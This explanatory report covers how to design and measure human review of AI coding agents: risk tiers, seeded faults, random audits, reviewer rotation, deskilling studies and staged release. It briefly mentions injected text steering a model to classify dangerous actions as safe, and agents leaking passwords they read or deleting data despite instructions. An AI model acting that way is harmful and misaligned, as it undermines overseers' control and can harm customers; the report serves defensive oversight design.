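Risk-tiered review gives more human attention to actions that could do more harm. The table compares four schemes.

| Scheme | What can proceed without a person | What needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Kang, for regulated firms | Internal changes with no link to regulated functions | Deployment of customer-facing code; both the plan and the deployment for functions such as credit approval |
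| AWS, for AI agents | Reading data | One approval for low-risk changes; stricter approval for payments, deletions and outside messages |
| Anthropic, for software teams | Deployment to a development environment, which customers don't use | The specification, the plan, the merging of code and the production release |
| *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* | Low-risk, reversible actions | Actions that are high-impact, irreversible, external, new or uncertain |

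The schemes broadly agree, but they leave gaps. AWS lets agents read data freely, although an agent that has read a password can leak it in its next message. Anthropic's sample settings for a regulated company bar the agent from reading stored secrets.

Kang intends uncertain cases to go to the highest tier. But in the published procedure, the check for direct effects on customers comes before the check for uncertainty, and any change with such effects goes to the middle tier. The new refund limit would therefore go there even if nobody was sure whether the regulator counts refunds as money transfers, and a person would approve its deployment but not its plan. The procedure would also let an agent irreversibly delete internal personal records without human approval if the deletion had no link to customers or regulated functions. Checking for uncertainty earlier and adding a rule for irreversible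 internal changes would fix both problems.

The schemes also differ on whether a language model may judge the risk. AWS says that a model exposed to the same untrusted content as the request should not make the final decision, because an attacker's text could cause it to classify a dangerous action as safe. Anthropic's auto mode relies on a model for many such judgements, though users can add fixed prohibitions. Fixed rules are harder to manipulate, but they may not detect what an unfamiliar script will do. A company could combine the two by using rules to set the minimum tier and letting the model only raise it.

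There is still little evidence that tiers work. Kang estimates that his scheme would preserve about 91% of the speed of ungoverned agents, assuming that 70% of tasks need no human approval and run at 98% of full speed, while the rest run at 55% or 85%. No company's results support these assumptions yet. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) derives tiers from a cost formula in which unreviewed errors lead to further errors. It recommends reviewing about a fifth of actions when the expected harm from each is a third of the review cost, and all of them when the harm exceeds that cost. But the formula assumes reviewed actions cause no harm, so it overstates what a weak reviewer can achieve. Jha and colleagues list validating oversight that varies with risk among the unsolved research problems.

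### Who should set the tiers

Developers already decide informally which tasks to keep and which to give to AI. Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, observed 14 developers in Bangladesh building software with AI, and no two kept the same set of tasks. Many chose the project's software packages themselves, because a bad choice is easy to prevent but hard to detect later. Several also handled log-in systems and database structure themselves.

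Developers often had good reasons for their choices about oversight, but individual judgement also varies for reasons unrelated to risk. One developer accepted code he doubted because he had already paid for the AI's work. *Let the Agent Do It?* found that practitioners' oversight changes with time pressure as well as with the importance of the task. Developers should therefore be free to add a review, but removing one should require approval from someone who doesn't gain from the faster release.

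Anthropic gives the job to engineering leaders, who work with compliance and change-management staff to list the approvals that must remain. Technical staff then build the most important ones into settings that individual engineers can't switch off. Compliance staff are biased toward caution, because they may be blamed for an accident but rarely for a delay. If they put every change in the top tier, reviewers will have too little time for the dangerous ones. Someone responsible for delivery and someone who knows how failures affect customers should also take part in the decision.

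Tiers also need revision as evidence accumulates. Kang allows a class of changes to move down a tier if it has had at least 20 consecutive clean deployments, no anomalies and fewer than 5% of changes rejected, and if compliance staff approve. The first condition is weak because, even if 5% of deployments caused harm, 20 in a row would still be clean about 36% of the time. The rejection rate is worse, because a reviewer who approves everything without reading it helps the class qualify for less review.

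A company may also want people to keep some decisions that software could make well. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends reserving a share of these decisions for people so that overseers stay engaged and keep the skills they need to judge the rest. These reviews are closer to training, so many would look wasteful under the cost rule alone. The company should choose cases that teach reviewers something, such as a refund rule with several plausible loopholes.

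## How can a human check be designed and measured?

A company can test a reviewer much as it tests any other part of its pipeline. It gives her items whose correct answers it already knows and counts the faults she misses. It then changes the way she works and counts again. Airports have long tested the staff who check baggage X-rays this way.

### Seeded faults at airports

Bombs are so rare in airline passengers' bags that a screener's record on real bags is almost no evidence of whether she would notice one. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which a program adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a real bag. When the screener reports a threat, the screen shows whether the program had added it. If so, she checks the bag again without the added image. Her catch rate is the share of projected threats she reports. In the EU, a screener whose rate falls below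 a threshold must take extra training.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The program added a threat to 2.9% of bags. Some threats are much harder to find than others, so a screener's score depends partly on luck. To find out how much, the researchers split each screener's results at random into two halves and compared the scores to calculate reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people.

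About 100 threats per screener gave scores a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. If a score has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, its reliability should be at least 0.8, which took 214 threats on average. As screeners improved and their scores bunched near the top, it took more threats to tell them apart.

A reliable score can still measure the wrong thing, so Buser and colleagues also looked at 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who did better on projected threats also did better in these tests. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, compared with a higher share of the projected ones. A score of 90% on projected threats therefore doesn't mean a screener would find 90% of real prohibited items.

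Part of the difference may arise because some projected threats look fake. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) reports that about one image in six has this problem. For example, a bomb may lie at an odd angle in a tray where everything else is lined up. In the study, 83 screeners searched a set of 600 images and spotted badly aligned threats more easily. The effect was small. Without it, the miss rate at the airport that supplied the images would rise from 11.7% to about 12.8%.

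Seeded faults in code could be easier to recognise, especially if one security engineer writes them all in the same style. Real faults that got past earlier reviews are a good source, and the company can put them back into current changes. The pipeline must block the release of a seeded change even if the reviewer approves it.

### How many seeded faults are enough?

If reviewers catch a share h of n seeded faults, the 95% margin of error is about

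1.96 × √(h(1 − h)/n)

If reviewers catch 60% of 50 faults, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so their true catch rate could be anywhere from 46% to 74%. With 200 faults the margin falls to about 7 points, because halving it takes four times as many faults.

Ordinary work rarely contains enough known faults to measure what share of them a reviewer catches. Jarmak gives an example with 20 defects among 1,000 items. A random sample of 100 would contain about two of them, so missing one would change the measured catch rate by 50 percentage points.

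Screeners at the airport saw an average of 345 projected threats every six months. A code reviewer who reads ten changes a day, 3% of them seeded, would see only about 38 seeded changes in that time, which is too few to rank individual reviewers, let alone discipline them. A team of ten would see about 375, so the team's catch rate would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

The formula assumes that the results are independent. If ten reviewers all see the same 20 faults, the company has 200 results, but the margin of error is wider than the formula gives because the reviewers may all miss the same difficult fault. The method also assumes that the seeded faults resemble real ones. A company that seeds only wrong refund limits will not learn whether its reviewers notice a missing daily cap.

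A catch rate should also be reported with a false-block rate. The airport could not measure one with its system, because screeners stop bags over harmless items too, such as a large bottle of water. A software company can measure it by mixing in changes it knows to be sound, as METR did with its maintainers.

### Auditing a random sample

Seeded faults measure how well reviewers find known problems. A company can estimate how many real problems reviewers miss by having someone thoroughly examine a random sample of released changes.

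If a share d of released changes is defective, the chance that a sample of n contains no defects is (1 − d)^n. As in the example of Meta's audits, finding no defects in 300 changes puts the defect rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. At the same confidence, finding none in n changes puts the rate below about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 changes with no defects. If the auditors find one defect in their 300 changes, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%.

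This calculation assumes that the auditors miss nothing. If they catch only 60% of defects, a clean sample of 300 puts the true rate below about 1.7%, not 1%. A company can measure the auditors' catch rate by planting defects in the sample. It must also draw the sample from everything it released, because a list of reviewed changes would leave out those that skipped review under a standing permission. The result describes past work, so it may not hold after the company switches to a new coding agent.

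Auditing approved changes and seeding faults are more useful together. If an audit finds that 0.4% of approved changes are harmful, and reviewers catch 60% of seeded faults, then about 1% of the changes that reached the reviewers must have been harmful. A company needs both this share and the catch rate to decide which changes are worth reviewing.

Audits are a poor way to guard against rare disasters. Ruling out a disaster rate of one in 10,000 changes would take about 30,000 clean audits. A company can instead plant imitations of that disaster among the changes as often as it likes.

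### Fewer prompts and an unaided first look

Seeded faults also let a company compare two ways of working. It needs about 150 faults under each to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 60% to 75% in the share of faults caught.

In Yan's experiment, cutting the number of approval prompts from eighteen to ten did not raise the catch rate. The case for filtering out harmless prompts is stronger, though indirect. Buser and colleagues cite laboratory research in which people missed more targets when targets were rare. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a program that removes 90% of the harmless ones raises that share to about one in 100.

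Seeding faults into 3% of items would make faults even more common, and airports use projected threats partly for this reason. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the catch rate for projected threats rose over the four years, but the researchers could not tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the images.

People may also look less carefully when they expect a machine to help. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of breast cancer screening in which doctors detected less when they expected AI support. One remedy is to make the reviewer record her own verdict before she sees the machine's. Psychologists call such techniques cognitive forcing. The paper recommends research into them, which is not evidence that they would work at an approval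 gate. The method also takes longer, because the reviewer begins without the AI's hints about where to look.

### Making claims cheap to check

Giving reviewers better information has the strongest experimental support, because it greatly raised the catch rate in the Hossain study. But that study used short approval decisions, and a plan for a new software feature takes much longer to judge.

Felder and colleagues tested their plan-review tool, Waypoint, on this longer kind of task. Each of 16 developers planned two new features for an unfamiliar bookmark manager, one with Waypoint and one with a coding agent's ordinary plan mode. The researchers varied the order of the tools and tasks. The developers stopped once they accepted a plan, and agents then built all 32 plans without supervision.

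| | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to review and revise a plan | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Separate comments and requests | 54 | 83 |
| Requests for tests or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Corrections or additions to what the software should do | 7 | 15 |
| Requests about the plan's presentation | 12 | 7 |
| Developers' accepted requests that the agent carried out | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |
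| Average AI cost of building the feature | $3.29 | $4.15 |

With Waypoint, developers were also more willing to let the agent proceed on its own, but they did no better on a quiz about the code and the plan. The quiz had only three questions, so it could easily have missed a modest gain. Still, a tool that raises confidence more than understanding could lead people to approve things they should question.

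The review may not explain the better record of carrying out requests, because Waypoint also instructs the agent to document evidence for each criterion as it builds. The tests of the finished features don't show whether the review helped, since all 32 versions passed them, as did 16 that agents built without a plan. One version passed despite leaving out the web and mobile parts of its plan.

The study did not measure how often developers catch errors in a plan. A follow-up could put one false assumption in each plan, such as a claim that deleted bookmarks already disappear from search, and count how many developers challenge it.

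A link to the relevant test result probably helps a reviewer more than a fluent explanation of why the change is safe. Felder and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether or not it was right, while sources could help them judge when to rely on it.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about AI-written changes. Reviewers wanted each change to have a limited scope, project-specific reasons, evidence beyond the automated tests, an author who answers questions, and someone responsible for the code after the merge. The survey did not test whether these things help reviewers catch more faults, but a company can easily require most of them.

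### Rotation and second approvers

Airports rotate screeners because attention fades within minutes. The EU limits X-ray screening to 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over time. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study in which screeners' catch rate began to fall after ten minutes under a high workload, by 2% at first and then faster.

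This is evidence for frequent breaks, but it doesn't show that rotating reviewers would prevent habituation, which may develop over months of reviewing the same agent's work. To prevent habituation, Yu and colleagues recommend rotation so that no one reviews too large a share of an agent's changes. They also suggest a second inspection after a long run of approvals, and showing reviewers their approval rates beside later defects. They tested none of these measures.

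Rotation can move a change away from the one person who remembers a relevant past fraud. Long runs of approvals are also normal where most changes are sound. If 99% of changes deserve approval, a reviewer who makes no mistakes has about a 37% chance of approving 100 in a row. The display is more promising, because a rising approval rate is worrying mainly if defects rise with it.

A second approver, like a second AI reviewer, helps only by catching faults the first one misses. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20 of the same 50 seeded faults. If their misses were independent, they would both miss about 8, and together they would catch 84%. If they both miss 14, together they catch only 72%, which is 12 points more than one reviewer alone for twice the work. The company can measure how many faults both miss by giving them the same seeded faults to review separately.

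The second reviewer should not see the first one's decision, because an approval from a respected colleague may discourage her from looking closely. Either reviewer may also be less careful if she knows that someone else is checking.

### Do people lose the skill to check?

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the human part harder. Designers automate what they can and leave people with the rest, which, according to Felder and colleagues, includes monitoring the machine, diagnosing its failures and intervening in exceptional cases. These tasks take skills that people keep by practising. The more reliable the machine is, the less practice its operator gets before she has to take over. Bainbridge concluded that highly automated systems may need more investment in training.

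The study by Budzyń and colleagues is the best-known recent evidence. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. Nineteen doctors took part, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

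Before doctors began using the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without the AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). With the AI switched on, the rate was 25.3%, but the difference from the original 28.4% could be due to chance.

The cause of the fall is disputed. Poland suspended its national screening programme at about the same time, which freed the clinics to see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, an expert on clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the extra workload might explain the result. The mix of patients also changed, though the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The fall was largest at the two clinics with the highest starting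 rates, which might have been high by chance. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change. In a later reply to critics, members of the team described the work as a source of hypotheses, not a definitive result.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no loss of skill in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before using AI, while using it, and after they stopped using it. The study measured the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among experienced doctors, this share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it, and 27.2% afterwards. Among inexperienced doctors, it was 31.9%, 39.5%, and 36.3%. Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first.

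This doesn't refute the Polish result. The figures for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall of about 5 points. The less experienced doctors were also learning throughout the study, which could have hidden a loss. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the time they were tested, while the Polish doctors still used it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI.

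If so, the Polish doctors may have become less attentive without losing any skill, which seems more plausible after three months than a loss of skill. That would still be a concern for an approval gate, because a reviewer who works with AI every day is in the same position as those doctors.

In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) object to treating every such change as harm. Doctors who no longer need to search each frame for polyps may pay more attention to blind spots or to deciding which growths matter. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods of work or simulation with the AI off, and measuring performance separately with and without it. The right amount of practice and its effect are unknown.

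A software company could adapt this by having reviewers read some changes without an AI summary, after seeding faults in some of them. If the share of seeded faults that reviewers catch unaided falls from one quarter to the next, they need more practice. They should also practise finding the cause of a failure in code they did not write, because they will have to do this when the AI cannot help.

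### When protection comes after release

A reviewer has to recognise a fault before it does damage. A staged release doesn't require this, as the CrowdStrike failure showed, but it needs monitoring that detects harm to the first few customers and a working way to roll back to the previous version.

The first stage has to be large enough for the fault to appear. If a fault affects one customer in 1,000, a stage with 500 customers has only a 39% chance of including anyone it affects, while a stage with 3,000 has a 95% chance. The company must also wait long enough between stages for faults to appear, and it must monitor more than crashes, because a crash count will not reveal that the service is refusing valid refunds.

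Rollback can also fail. Jarmak describes a database incident in which the same failure could reach both the live data and the recovery copy. An agent whose instructions warn against deleting data can still delete it, so the recovery copy has to be stored where the agent's permissions don't extend. A company can test rollback by releasing a deliberately broken version to a test group and timing how long the software takes to detect and reverse it.

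Staged release and monitoring come too late for some harms, such as a leaked password. Other faults stay hidden during the early stages. Fraudsters might take months to discover that the refund limit has no daily cap, and by then every customer has the new version. Someone whom a loan program wrongly refuses may never learn of the mistake, so there is no complaint for monitoring to count.

When nothing can limit a harm after release, a company has to prevent it beforehand or accept the risk. Its seeded faults should therefore include many that would cause such harm, even if they are rare in ordinary work, because these are the faults that do the most damage when a reviewer misses them.
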